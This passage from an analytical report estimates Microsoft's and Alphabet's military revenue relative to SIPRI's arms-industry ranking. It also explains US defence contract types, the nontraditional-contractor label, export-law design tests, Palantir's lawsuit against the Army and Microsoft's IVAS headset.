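Shared contracts cause the opposite problem, because every firm that holds one can claim its full headline value. They also cover only part of each firm's business. In July 2026 Oracle won a separate ten-year software deal. *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War* (Collins, 2026) reports that the deal combines Oracle's existing licences in one contract. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) If the Pentagon spends the full $7 billion, Oracle will receive $700 million a year from it. Pentagon obligations to Oracle under JWCC, the shared contract, come to about $32 million a year. An estimate of Oracle's military sales based on JWCC alone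 would then miss more than 95% of them.

### A low and a high estimate

The estimates below use Microsoft's revenue for the year to June 2025 and Alphabet's for calendar year 2025, because those periods best match the dates of the contract figures. Microsoft's revenue has grown since, so the same military sales would now be a slightly smaller share.

The low estimate counts only JWCC obligations. It assumes that Sweetspot's figures are right, that the obligations built up over about three years, and that they all became revenue in that time. Microsoft's $237.0 million then comes to $79 million a year, or 0.03% of its revenue, and Google's $21.6 million comes to $7.2 million a year, or 0.002% of Alphabet's. These figures almost certainly understate sales to armed forces, since they leave out any other Microsoft products the Pentagon buys.

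The high estimate tries to include everything, and most of it rests on assumptions.

| Source of annual revenue | Microsoft | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| JWCC orders | $0.41 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Office software and AI tools for the Pentagon | $0.80 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Foreign armed forces | $0.44 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Classified work and subcontracts | $1.65 billion | $0.44 billion |
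| Total | $3.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Share of total revenue | 1.2% | 0.2% |

For JWCC, the table uses Sweetspot's split of obligations to estimate each firm's share of the $3.9 billion of orders, and spreads that share over three years. It assumes that customers exercise every option.

For office software, the estimate assumes that the Pentagon pays Microsoft $400 a year for each of two million users. Microsoft's fullest business package has a list price of over $600, but a customer this size would expect a large discount. For Google, the estimate assumes the same price for 250,000 users, the number of US Army staff for whom Google announced its office software in 2022. It then adds the full $200 million ceiling of an AI contract that the Pentagon gave Google in 2025, as though Google had earned all of it in a year.

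The table's figure for Microsoft's sales to foreign armed forces is based on the assumption that it has ten such customers as large as Israel's defence ministry. This is generous, because the leaked ranking put that ministry first among Microsoft's foreign military customers. The figure for Google is $0.1 billion. Google's biggest known contract of this kind is a seven-year, $1.2 billion cloud deal with the Israeli government, shared with Amazon. Half of that would be about $86 million a year, even if the army were the only user.

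The last row is based on the assumption that classified work and subcontracts bring in as much as everything else combined. The only evidence behind it is that such work exists. If it brings in nothing, Microsoft's total falls to $1.65 billion and Alphabet's to $0.44 billion. If it brings in three times as much as everything else, the totals rise to $6.6 billion and $1.8 billion, and the shares are still only 2.3% and 0.4%.

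Oracle's figures offer a rough check. Its JWCC income and its software deal together come to about 23 times its JWCC income alone. Applying that ratio to the low estimates gives $1.8 billion for Microsoft and $0.17 billion for Google, both within the ranges. But Oracle isn't an ideal model for either firm. Like Microsoft, it sold software to the Pentagon for decades before the cloud existed, while Google had little to sell the Pentagon until recently.

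An upper bound for JWCC needs far fewer assumptions. If one firm won every order, the Pentagon spent the entire $9 billion, and the firm earned it all in a single year, the contract would make up 3.2% of Microsoft's revenue or 2.2% of Alphabet's. The actual share must be lower, because the contract runs for several years and Amazon already has more than half of the obligations. The calculation shows, without any inside information, that JWCC alone can't make either company mostly military, but it doesn't cover their other military sales.

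The successor contract will raise this bound. DISA asked for offers in September 2026, and *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) put the potential value at $21.6 billion. On the same impossible assumptions, that would be 7.7% of Microsoft's revenue or 5.4% of Alphabet's. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that DISA also wants to include more than the present four companies. According to AFCEA, it plans a marketplace for third-party suppliers alongside the core contract. If those suppliers resell Microsoft's or Google's cloud, part of the money will again be hidden.

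### How the estimates compare with SIPRI's list

Microsoft could still qualify for SIPRI's list if only 1% of its revenue were military. The lowest arms revenue of any company on the list was $1.07 billion in 2024. In 2025, Palantir ranked 93rd with $1.37 billion, so the lowest figure was no higher than that.

At the high estimate of $3.3 billion, Microsoft would have ranked about 48th in 2024, next to the American helicopter maker Textron. Its low estimate is less than a tenth of the amount needed for a place on the list. Alphabet's high estimate of $0.9 billion falls just short of the list. A firm that earned $9 billion from JWCC in one year, which is impossible, would rank 19th, just below the defence services company Leidos.

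These comparisons overstate the software firms' arms revenue, because SIPRI counts only goods and services made specifically for military use. It would exclude the two million ordinary office licences, which are general-purpose products. Without them, and still assuming that classified work and subcontracts equal the rest, Microsoft's high estimate is $1.7 billion, which is enough for the list. If SIPRI also treated rented computing power as general-purpose, Microsoft might have very little arms revenue left. JWCC is hard to classify because its services are commercial, but AFCEA reports that the providers had to build versions for secret and top secret data that did not exist commercially.

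The 2024 ranking by Scarazzato and colleagues omits both Microsoft and Google without giving a reason. For 2025, SIPRI named two AI-focused companies that had joined the list, Anduril and Palantir, which suggests that Microsoft and Google had not. SIPRI already knew about their military work in 2021, when it described Google, Microsoft and Oracle as deepening their involvement in the arms industry. Microsoft won an army headset contract worth up to $22 billion that year.

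Microsoft and Google are probably missing from SIPRI's ranking for one or more of three reasons: their arms revenue may be too small, SIPRI may treat most of what they sell as general-purpose, or it may lack the data to rank them. SIPRI does rank computer companies and firms with a low military share, so neither trait explains their absence. Fujitsu, the Japanese information technology group, ranked 64th in 2024 with $2.19 billion of arms revenue, 9.3% of its total revenue. Its rival NEC ranked 83rd, with a share of 6.8%. The lowest share on the list was 4.3%, at the Chinese nuclear company CNNC.

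SIPRI ranks some companies using very uncertain estimates of their arms revenue. One is SpaceX, a private company that didn't publish accounts for 2024. Scarazzato and colleagues estimated its arms revenue that year at $1.81 billion, up 103% from $0.89 billion, which moved it from 106th place to 77th. They marked the estimates for SpaceX and ten other companies as highly uncertain. They gave no total revenue for SpaceX, so readers can't calculate its military share from their table.

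SIPRI doesn't give a margin of error for its SpaceX estimate. SpaceX would drop off the list if the true figure were 41% lower, and would rank about 55th if it were 50% higher. The doubling is hard to interpret because an estimate based on contract awards can jump when the government announces a large contract, even if the company didn't deliver much more that year.

Microsoft's range is far wider than SpaceX's. Its high estimate is about 42 times its low one, and for Alphabet the ratio is about 120. SpaceX mainly sells the military rocket launches and satellite services, which are few and expensive, and the government announces many of the contracts. Microsoft's military sales are mostly licences and cloud services that the Pentagon buys in thousands of small transactions, often from other companies.

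## Reading the contracts: cost rules, commercial terms and the nontraditional label

Two firms can each earn $100 million a year from the Pentagon on very different terms. One spends the government's money developing something only an army would buy, and government auditors check its payroll records, while the other sells the Pentagon the same software it sells to banks, at much the same price. The contract terms show who took the risk, who paid for development and how closely officials can examine the firm's costs. They are weaker evidence of how military the work is, partly because Congress keeps changing them to attract new suppliers.

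### Four ways to sell to the Pentagon

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the firm's costs, within limits, plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm delivers for an agreed sum whatever the work costs. A commercial purchase normally has a fixed price too, but the firm is selling something of a kind it also sells or offers to the public. An "other transaction" is an agreement outside most procurement law. Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for research and prototypes, and for production if the prototype works.

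| Contract type | Who pays for overruns | Who pays for development | What the government may audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement | Government | Government | Nearly all the cost records behind the work |
| Negotiated fixed-price | Firm | Usually the government, through the price | The cost estimates behind the price, if the firm had to certify them |
| Commercial purchase | Firm | Firm, which recovers the money from all its customers | Very little, though officials can compare the price with other sales |
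| Other transaction | Negotiable | Often shared | Mostly what the agreement allows |

Suppose a firm expects a new radar to cost $100 million to develop, and it ends up costing $130 million. Under a cost-reimbursement contract with a fixed fee of $8 million, the government pays $138 million and the firm still earns its fee. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the firm loses $22 million. Boeing took that risk on the KC-46A tanker and the T-7A trainer, and overruns on fixed-price work account for much of its defence division's loss in 2024. A fixed price therefore does not show that a product is civilian.

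A cost-reimbursement contract is better evidence of defence work, because a government rarely agrees to cover a supplier's costs unless it wants something that nobody sells yet. But the Pentagon also pays for medical research this way, and it buys many weapons at fixed prices.

Software firms tend to dislike cost reimbursement. A hypothetical vendor charges every customer $5 million a year. Serving one more customer costs it $0.5 million, and that customer's share of the year's research and overheads is $1.5 million. With an 8% fee on those costs, a cost-reimbursement contract would bring in $2.16 million, with nothing towards earlier years of development. The vendor will want to sell on commercial terms, but an official might reasonably ask why the Army should pay more than twice what the service costs.

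Other transactions are the hardest of the four to interpret, because the terms are whatever the two sides negotiated. Microsoft, a mostly civilian company, signed one of these unusual contracts with the army to adapt a commercial headset for infantry, a plainly military product.

Anyone can look up an ordinary contract on USAspending.gov. The award record shows the type of pricing, whether the agency used commercial procedures and whether the contract is subject to the Cost Accounting Standards, the US rules on how contractors record and charge costs on certain government contracts. It doesn't show how many of those standards apply. Other transaction agreements have often been missing from the site, so finding none there doesn't mean that a firm has none.

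### What counts as commercial

In US procurement law, a commercial product is broadly a type of product that private businesses or the general public use, and that a firm has sold or offered to them. An offer is enough, so a product can qualify before it has a civilian buyer. Minor changes to suit a military customer don't disqualify it.

The contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, decides whether a product is commercial and has 30 days after the award to write down the reasons. Under section 3456 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, a product that a Pentagon officer has once bought on commercial terms generally stays commercial for later purchases, even with minor modifications. Reversing that decision requires a written finding by a senior official. This matters for software updated every few weeks, because an old decision can apply to a product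 that has since changed a good deal.

The legal category also includes things with no civilian market. Section 3457, in the same part of the U.S. Code, lets an agency treat anything from a nontraditional defense contractor as commercial. Section 3458 lets the Pentagon invite proposals for "innovative" products and treat what it buys that way as commercial, provided the price is fixed. A start-up that makes only attack drones could in principle sell them as commercial products, so the word "commercial" in a contract record doesn't necessarily mean that civilians use the product.

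The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy, strengthened the default of buying commercially. According to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, section 1822 makes commercial products the procedural starting point. Officials now need senior-level paperwork to choose something else.

### Palantir's lawsuit against the Army

Palantir owes part of its position in the US Army to an older version of that preference. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies to do market research before they ask for bids, to find out whether a commercial product could meet their needs as sold, with modifications, or if they reasonably adjusted the requirement. They must also write their requirements so that commercial suppliers can compete "to the maximum extent practicable".

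The Army had spent years and billions of dollars on the Distributed Common Ground System, software that combines intelligence from many sources for analysts and commanders. Some units in Afghanistan found it hard to use and asked for Palantir's software instead. In December 2015 the Army invited bids on a contract worth about $206 million for one company to develop and integrate the next version. Palantir complained that these terms left no way to offer finished software at a fixed price.

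Palantir first protested to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal contract disputes for Congress, and lost in May 2016. It sued in the Court of Federal Claims at the end of June. The Army argued that it had done its market research. It said it had sent industry several requests for information and concluded that it couldn't buy the system as a commercial product because large parts of the work weren't available commercially.

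Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for Palantir on 31 October 2016. She found that the Army had asked firms about their ability to do development work without properly examining whether an existing product would meet its needs, and she barred it from awarding the contract until it had done so. The Army appealed, arguing that it had met its duty and that the court should presume officials had acted properly. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the ruling in September 2018, but neither court ordered the Army to buy from Palantir.

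By then the Army had changed course. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon to compete for work worth up to $876 million over ten years. Each had to bring a working product, and soldiers tried both. The Army picked Palantir's a year later.

The case supports both sides of the argument about Palantir. The company won by insisting that it sold a commercial product, and it did sell its software to banks at the time. But it wanted to supply an army's main intelligence system. The duty to consider commercial products concerns where a product comes from and whether it would meet the need, so a judge applying it has no reason to ask whether the seller is a defence contractor.

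In 2025 the Army put its business with Palantir into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It replaced 15 contracts on which Palantir was the prime contractor and 60 related contracts. The Army said it would get volume discounts and stop paying the fees that resellers add. As with the Pentagon's cloud contract, the ceiling does not commit the Army to spending that amount. If the Army spent it all, the average would be $1 billion a year, compared with SIPRI's estimate of $1.37 billion for all of Palantir's military revenue in 2025.

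The agreement will make Palantir look more like an established defence supplier to anyone who counts prime contracts by value, partly because Palantir now directly handles sales that used to go through resellers.

### The nontraditional test, term by term

A firm can be a major military supplier and still be "nontraditional" in US law. Section 3014 of title 10 of the U.S. Code applies that label to an entity that is not performing any Defense Department contract or subcontract under full coverage of the Cost Accounting Standards, and has not performed one for at least a year before the Pentagon asked for bids.

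The law firm McCarter & English reads "entity" as a legal entity, noting that nothing in the section adds affiliates together. On that reading, if Google Public Sector LLC bids, only its own contracts count, not those of its parent, Alphabet. One corporate group can therefore contain both traditional and nontraditional companies.

Under "full coverage", a business unit must follow every cost accounting standard and file a detailed description of the firm's accounting practices. This applies if the unit receives a single covered contract of $100 million or more, or received that much in covered awards during its previous accounting year. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026) raised the threshold from $50 million on 1 October 2026. Below the threshold there is only modified coverage, which doesn't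 disqualify a firm from the nontraditional label. Modified coverage involved four of the 19 standards when the board proposed the change. The accounting firm CohnReznick reports that two of the 19, and most of two others, were removed in August 2026.

Many contracts don't count towards either threshold. Contracts for commercial products and services are exempt at any value, and so are contracts with small businesses. Firm-fixed-price contracts are exempt if the firm won them in real price competition and didn't have to certify its costs. Negotiated contracts of up to $35 million are also exempt.

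The look-back covers the year before each solicitation, the Pentagon's request for bids. The label therefore applies to a particular purchase, and a firm can have it for one solicitation but not for another a month later.

"Contract or subcontract" means that a firm with no prime contracts can still fail to qualify as nontraditional if it does enough covered work on another company's weapon. The work must be for the Defense Department, so a large cost-reimbursement contract with NASA doesn't count.

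Coverage can also depend on how the government writes the contract. Under a shared contract such as JWCC, the board's rule tests each order separately. For a contract with a single firm, officials look at the ceiling on the day of the award. If the Army signed its Palantir agreement today, the $10 billion ceiling would be far over the limit, even if the Army then ordered very little. Palantir would still avoid coverage if the agreement provided only for commercial products and services. Its status would then depend on its software being described as commercial, the issue it took to court in 2016.

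### How a firm with $900 million of Pentagon sales can pass

An imaginary company, Ashdown, wins $900 million of Pentagon business in 2027.

| Ashdown's Pentagon awards | Value | Do the standards apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Software subscriptions on commercial terms | $500 million | No, because they are commercial |
| Firm-fixed-price contracts won against rival bidders | $300 million | No, because price competition set the price |
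| Two contracts of $30 million each, with no rival bidder | $60 million | No, because each is below $35 million |
| One cost-reimbursement contract | $40 million | Yes, with modified coverage |

Only $40 million counts, well under the $100 million needed for full coverage, so Ashdown is a nontraditional defense contractor. It would be one even if it had no civilian customers.

Under the old thresholds, the two $30 million contracts would also have counted, bringing Ashdown's covered awards to $100 million, twice the old limit of $50 million. Its next covered contract would therefore have come under full coverage, and Ashdown would have lost the label. The difference comes entirely from the thresholds, since Ashdown sells the same things in both cases.

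Ashdown then loses the nontraditional label on 1 March 2028, when it starts a fully covered $120 million cost-reimbursement contract to adapt its software to a missile-defence radar. It finishes on 28 February 2030 and takes on no other fully covered work, so it qualifies again for any solicitation issued from 1 March 2031.

Looking only at the big contract can give the wrong date. Suppose Ashdown also won a $45 million covered contract in September 2028, in the same accounting year as the radar work. That contract would have had modified coverage on its own, but after the larger award it comes under full coverage too. If it runs until the end of 2031, Ashdown has to wait until January 2033.

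Ashdown could also have put the radar work into a separate subsidiary. On McCarter & English's reading, the subsidiary would become a traditional contractor and the parent would keep the nontraditional label. The firm recommends this sort of planning to its clients but warns that the Pentagon could write a rule that treats affiliated companies as one.

### What the 2026 act changed

Before December 2025, the nontraditional label was useful mainly for other transactions. A nontraditional firm can pursue a prototype agreement directly, while a traditional one must team up with a nontraditional firm or pay a substantial part of the cost, as Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025) explained. The 2026 act, signed on 18 December 2025, made the label much more useful without changing its definition.

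Section 1826 exempts nontraditional firms' products and services from three sets of rules. The firms no longer have to certify their cost or pricing data. They are also exempt from the government's principles on which costs it will pay for, which exclude things like alcohol and entertainment, and from the Pentagon's requirements for contractors' accounting, estimating and purchasing systems. According to the consultancy Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor*, officials could already grant such relief at their discretion. It is now mandatory and has no dollar limit.

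An official who wants to apply the old rules to a particular contract needs a written decision from the head of the contracting office and has to notify Congress within 60 days. The price must still be fair and reasonable, but the contracting officer has to judge that by comparing prices, and there may be no comparable price for Ashdown's $120 million radar software.

The exemption also applies to subcontractors. If Boeing buys a component from a nontraditional firm for a military aircraft, the supplier's work is exempt even though Boeing's is not.

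The act also relaxed the rules for other firms. Section 1806 raised the basic threshold for the Cost Accounting Standards from $2.5 million to $35 million. The threshold for certified pricing data rose from $2.5 million to $10 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Both changes apply to contracts signed after 30 June 2026.

A contract above $35 million can bring a firm under the standards, but the firm remains nontraditional until it reaches full coverage at $100 million. Congress set the $35 million threshold, and the board chose the $100 million one in the rule it published on 1 September 2026.

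The board estimated from five years of contract data that the higher limit would cut the number of fully covered entities from 773 to 564. The 209 entities no longer fully covered accounted for less than 1% of the dollars. The rule also lets an existing contractor move to modified coverage at the start of its next accounting year, if it falls below the new limit and has no unresolved breaches of the standards. A firm whose year starts in January could switch on 1 January 2027. If the one-year period starts then, which seems the natural reading, the firm would become nontraditional for solicitations from January 2028 without any change in its work.

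Section 1826 didn't need a regulation to take effect, but officials generally work from regulations. McCarter & English found in June 2026 that the Pentagon's purchasing rules didn't yet reflect the change and that many contracting officers didn't know about it. In Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), the lawyer Dan Ramish expected the Pentagon to need new and much simpler rules of its own. Until it writes them, contracting officers may treat the same firm differently.

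The definition could also change, since Congress passes a defence act every year. In December 2026 the 2027 act was still a bill. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, judged the reforms in the House and Senate versions more modest than the previous year's. The outline in the House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027* includes amendments to other transactions and to certain purchasing thresholds. Changes like these could alter the benefits of the label even if the wording of section 3014 stays the same. For any particular purchase, the safe course is to check section 3014 as it stood on the date of the solicitation.

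### Is the label any use?

The argument for the label is that cost rules keep good suppliers away, because a software firm new to them would have to build a separate accounting system before its first sale. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about why they do or don't sell to the Pentagon. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law, which Bowne ranks among the biggest obstacles. BRG, in *New Year, New Rules for Department of War Contractors*, likewise expects section 1826 to make it easier for software and AI companies to enter the defence market.

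This is decent evidence that firms dislike the rules, but weaker evidence that removing them will bring in many new firms. Bowne was a US military lawyer, and companies willing to discuss the Pentagon may be keener on it than those that aren't. The relief also goes largely to firms that already sell to the military. According to PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, section 1826 might affect more than 90% of the defence industrial base. If that is right, nearly every American defence supplier is "nontraditional". The exceptions are the few hundred fully covered entities, though they held contracts worth about $1.2 trillion over the five years the board studied.

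Critics object that the label reflects a firm's accounting history rather than its military involvement. In 2025, a Senate proposal would have also let a firm qualify if it charged less than $1.1 million a year of its research and bidding costs to cost-reimbursement contracts. Washington Technology's *NDAA would let large contractors keep ‘non-traditional’ status indefinitely* (2025) reported the worry that a company with billions in defence sales could keep the label permanently by sticking to fixed-price contracts. Congress dropped the proposal from the final act.

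Dropping it removed one way for a firm to keep the label but left others. A large fixed-price contract with no rival bidder can still bring a firm under full coverage and make it lose the label, which the Senate's version could have let it keep. But Ashdown's $900 million in military business fits under the existing test, and nothing in the test rules out $9 billion.

The oddest results involve foreign companies. At most two of the Cost Accounting Standards apply to a foreign firm, so it can never be subject to full coverage. On that reading, Rheinmetall is a nontraditional defense contractor even though it now sells only arms. Honeywell, with a military share of 16%, almost certainly isn't one, because it has done large amounts of covered work for the Pentagon. McCarter & English concede that Congress probably didn't intend this and that contracting officers may resist it.

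So a firm with the label could be almost anything, from a payroll start-up to an ammunition factory. Lacking the label is more informative, because a firm that fails the test has recently done a large amount of covered work for the Pentagon that was neither commercial nor openly competed at a fixed price. That is good evidence of a substantial defence business, although it may be only a small part of the company.

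## Judging whether the product itself is military

A firm can sell the Pentagon a billion dollars' worth of ordinary software, so neither its revenue nor its contracts show whether it makes military products. SIPRI's definition is based on the product itself, and covers goods and services "designed specifically for military purposes" and the technologies related to them. A howitzer clearly qualifies, but a cloud service or an AI model is harder to classify, because the vendor may have designed it for general use and then changed it, slightly or a great deal, for an army.

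### Cloud computing under SIPRI's definition

When an army buys a thousand office computers, SIPRI leaves them out because they are general-purpose goods. But if the army rents the same computing power from a vendor's data centre, it is buying an information technology service, which SIPRI might count as specific to the military.

Suppose an army places a $100 million cloud order. It spends $70 million on storage and processing and $20 million on the vendor's engineers, who move an intelligence database to the new system and keep it running. The last $10 million buys a program that matches drone footage to maps. If only what the vendor designed for the army counts, the military portion is $10 million. Counting the engineers' work as a military service raises it to $30 million, and treating the whole order as information technology for an armed force raises it to $100 million.

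All of these figures are defensible. SIPRI's definition doesn't mention cloud computing. It counts logistics and facilities management for armed forces, and running an army's computers seems no less military than running its buildings. But it leaves out electricity, and rented computing power is a lot like electricity, since every customer gets much the same thing.

SIPRI also used a wider test in a 2020 study of where the largest arms companies operate abroad. It included foreign subsidiaries that supplied dual-use goods if it could identify a military customer. By that standard, an arms company's foreign cloud subsidiary would count if a single army used its services.

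### "Specially designed" in US export law

US export law defines the design test more precisely, because a firm can face prosecution for exporting a controlled item without a licence. The State Department controls weapons and other "defense articles" through the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department has its own list for less sensitive military goods and dual-use technology. Many entries on both lists cover only items that are "specially designed" for what the entry describes.

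The two departments use essentially the same definition of "specially designed," according to the *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The definition has a "catch and release" structure, in which a broad opening part covers items and a set of exceptions then excludes some of them.

*Specially designed*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, gives the State Department's definition of the term. It covers an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance or function. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a defense article, whatever its properties.

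The Commerce Department illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage door opener. One entry on its list covers equipment for setting off explosive charges electrically. Someone could use a garage door opener's signal to set off a charge, but the opener isn't specially designed for explosives because it has a short range and fairly simple encoding. A device with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would count as specially designed.

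The releases apply to parts, accessories and software, but not to complete systems. An item needs only one of them.

| Release | What frees the item |
|---|---|
| Earlier ruling | The government has already decided that the item falls outside the controlled entry |
| Minor hardware | It is a screw, washer, wire or something else on a short list |
| Existing twin | It matches the function, performance, form and fit of an item used with uncontrolled products already in production |
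| Joint development | Its developers knew it would be for both controlled and uncontrolled products |
| General-purpose development | Its developers had no particular product or type of product in mind |

The Commerce Department has one more release, for items developed for products that it controls lightly or not at all.

Even if its account is true, a firm can use the releases for joint or general-purpose development only if it has documents from the time, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. Under the State Department's rules, knowing about a use includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a developer can't disclaim knowledge by deliberately not asking who the customers will be.

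BIS says that an item's first use and main market don't affect the development releases, because the firm meets the conditions while it is developing the item. For the existing-twin release, the original purpose doesn't matter either. A program that a firm wrote for spies and later sold unchanged to banks could qualify, although SIPRI might still count it as military because of its original design.

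A product can be "specially designed" without being military. The Commerce Department also uses the phrase for civilian goods, such as a gasket for a tractor. An exporter may have to apply the definition up to three times, first to the Munitions List, then to the military entries on the Commerce list, and then to the rest of that list. BIS warns that items often pass the State Department's test and fail the Commerce Department's.

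### A mapping program goes through the test

Ashdown, the imaginary software firm with $900 million of Pentagon business, sells a program that puts position reports from vehicles, cameras and phones on one map. Ports and fire brigades use it, and the Army wants it for command posts, where it will run alongside radars on the Munitions List. The relevant entry in the eCFR text of the list covers command-and-control systems specially designed to "integrate, incorporate, network, or employ" certain defense articles.

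The Army first buys the program unchanged. The program has no special property for connecting weapons, because it will plot any position report. The definition still covers it, because it is software for use with a defense article. The existing-twin release then excludes it, because the ports run the same program on ordinary computers.

Ashdown next adapts the program to read the Army's radio format. For software, the Commerce Department defines fit as the ability to connect with another item, and form as the design, logic flow and algorithms. In an example from BIS, an aircraft fuel pump still counts as equivalent to the civilian version if the maker only reshapes it to fit a military aircraft, but not if the maker also strengthens it to pump at higher pressure. By analogy, Ashdown's program stays free of the military controls if only its connections have changed. Ashdown has to classify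 the radio connector separately because it is a separate piece of software.

Then the Army pays for a module that takes ship positions from an airborne military radar, predicts each ship's course and sends the predictions to a missile battery. Ashdown developed the module to connect defense articles, and nobody else has anything like it, so it counts as "specially designed" and Ashdown needs a licence to export it.

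The part of the module that predicts a ship's course could be judged differently. Suppose Ashdown planned it from the start for civilian coastguard radars too, and has the design papers to prove it. The joint-development release would then free this part from control, even if the Army bought 95% of the copies. If Ashdown had not kept the papers, it would have to treat the same code as controlled.

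An AI model that a firm tunes on military images would probably lose the existing-twin release. That release requires the model to perform the same as the civilian version, and the tuning is meant to change its performance.

The test is good at finding features that a firm added for soldiers, but it doesn't show how much those features matter. A map that the firm left unchanged might be more important to a commander than a missile module it added. The test is also hard for outsiders to use, because firms usually classify their own products and rarely publish the paperwork.

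### From office licences to purpose-built systems

Without the design papers, an outsider can still look at how far a vendor has changed its product for armed forces.

| What the vendor supplies | What it changes for armed forces | Signs an outsider can see | Designed specifically for the military? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office licences | Price and terms | Same name and version as the civilian product, on sale to anyone | No |
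| Separate government cloud | Location, security and staffing | Pentagon security authorisation, separate data centres, staff with clearances | Arguable |
| Model configured on military data | Behaviour | Contract terms on military data sets, engineers working with units, changes to what the model refuses | At least the configured part |
| Purpose-built system | The whole design | A written military requirement, government development money, weapons testers, no civilian buyer | Yes |

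A customer with a separate cloud has secrets to protect, but they may have little to do with combat. An army protects its medical files as well as its battle plans. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of its cloud, including hardware that runs with no outside connection, was authorised for Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's rating for secret data. Customers could use its Gemini AI models there and at a top secret tier, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). These models may be nearly the same as the ones a bank uses.

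The number of military users does not show whether a product has been customised for the military. For example, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which gives staff access to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 with Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gave the June figure as 1.5 million daily users, but "daily" is doubtful. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the Pentagon's own count from 1 May, by which 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. That is between 3 and 15 prompts a month each. Most of them probably used the chatbot for office work, as a civilian would.

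Showing that a vendor is configuring a model for military work requires contract documents, which are rarely public. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. After a lawsuit, The Intercept published details from more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

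The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could give them test data sets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, to guide how they developed and released their technology. The agreements also include plans for "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

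These terms are strong evidence that the companies were doing more than selling subscriptions, but weaker evidence of what happened to the models. "Refinement" could mean training a separate military version, or it could mean passing on complaints that the developer fixes for every customer. xAI publicly went further, offering custom-built models for classified settings and engineers to work alongside the customer, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.

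Changing what a model refuses to do is another sign that it has been configured for military use, since a civilian chatbot may decline to discuss weapons. The Intercept (2026) published a document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract didn't contain it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft, although the request had been for final contracts only. The document is therefore evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI supplied.

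### Microsoft: the army headset

Microsoft sells products to the Pentagon at several of these stages. The most military was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset based on its commercial HoloLens that overlays computer images on the wearer's view.

The Army first signed an agreement with Microsoft in November 2018, worth $479,197,708.33 according to PC Gamer. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025) describes that agreement as worth up to $22 billion over ten years. The briefing seems to combine two awards, since DatacenterDynamics dates the $22 billion contract to 2021.

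More than 50 Microsoft employees objected to the product itself, and on 22 February 2019 they signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract (O'Brien, 2019, *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war*). They wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons" and wanted a say in how the company used their work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies".

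*Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that there was nothing to withhold, because Microsoft was developing new technology to make soldiers more lethal. The criticism is fair about IVAS. Nadella's answer works better for office software, since refusing to sell the Army a product that everyone else can buy would be withholding it. A company can decline to build a new combat headset and still sell the Army everything it already makes.

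IVAS became steadily less like a HoloLens. It had thermal and low-light sensors, a body-worn computer and a radio for sharing data within a company of soldiers. A wireless link showed soldiers the view from their rifle sights on the display, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The Army wanted IVAS to help soldiers find and shoot the enemy. As a complete system, it couldn't have qualified for the releases in export law that apply to parts and software. The civilian market for HoloLens doesn't make IVAS a civilian product.

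The price is another clue. For 2025 the Army requested $255 million for 3,162 headsets of the latest version, or about $81,000 each. Microsoft launched the commercial HoloLens 2 at $3,500.

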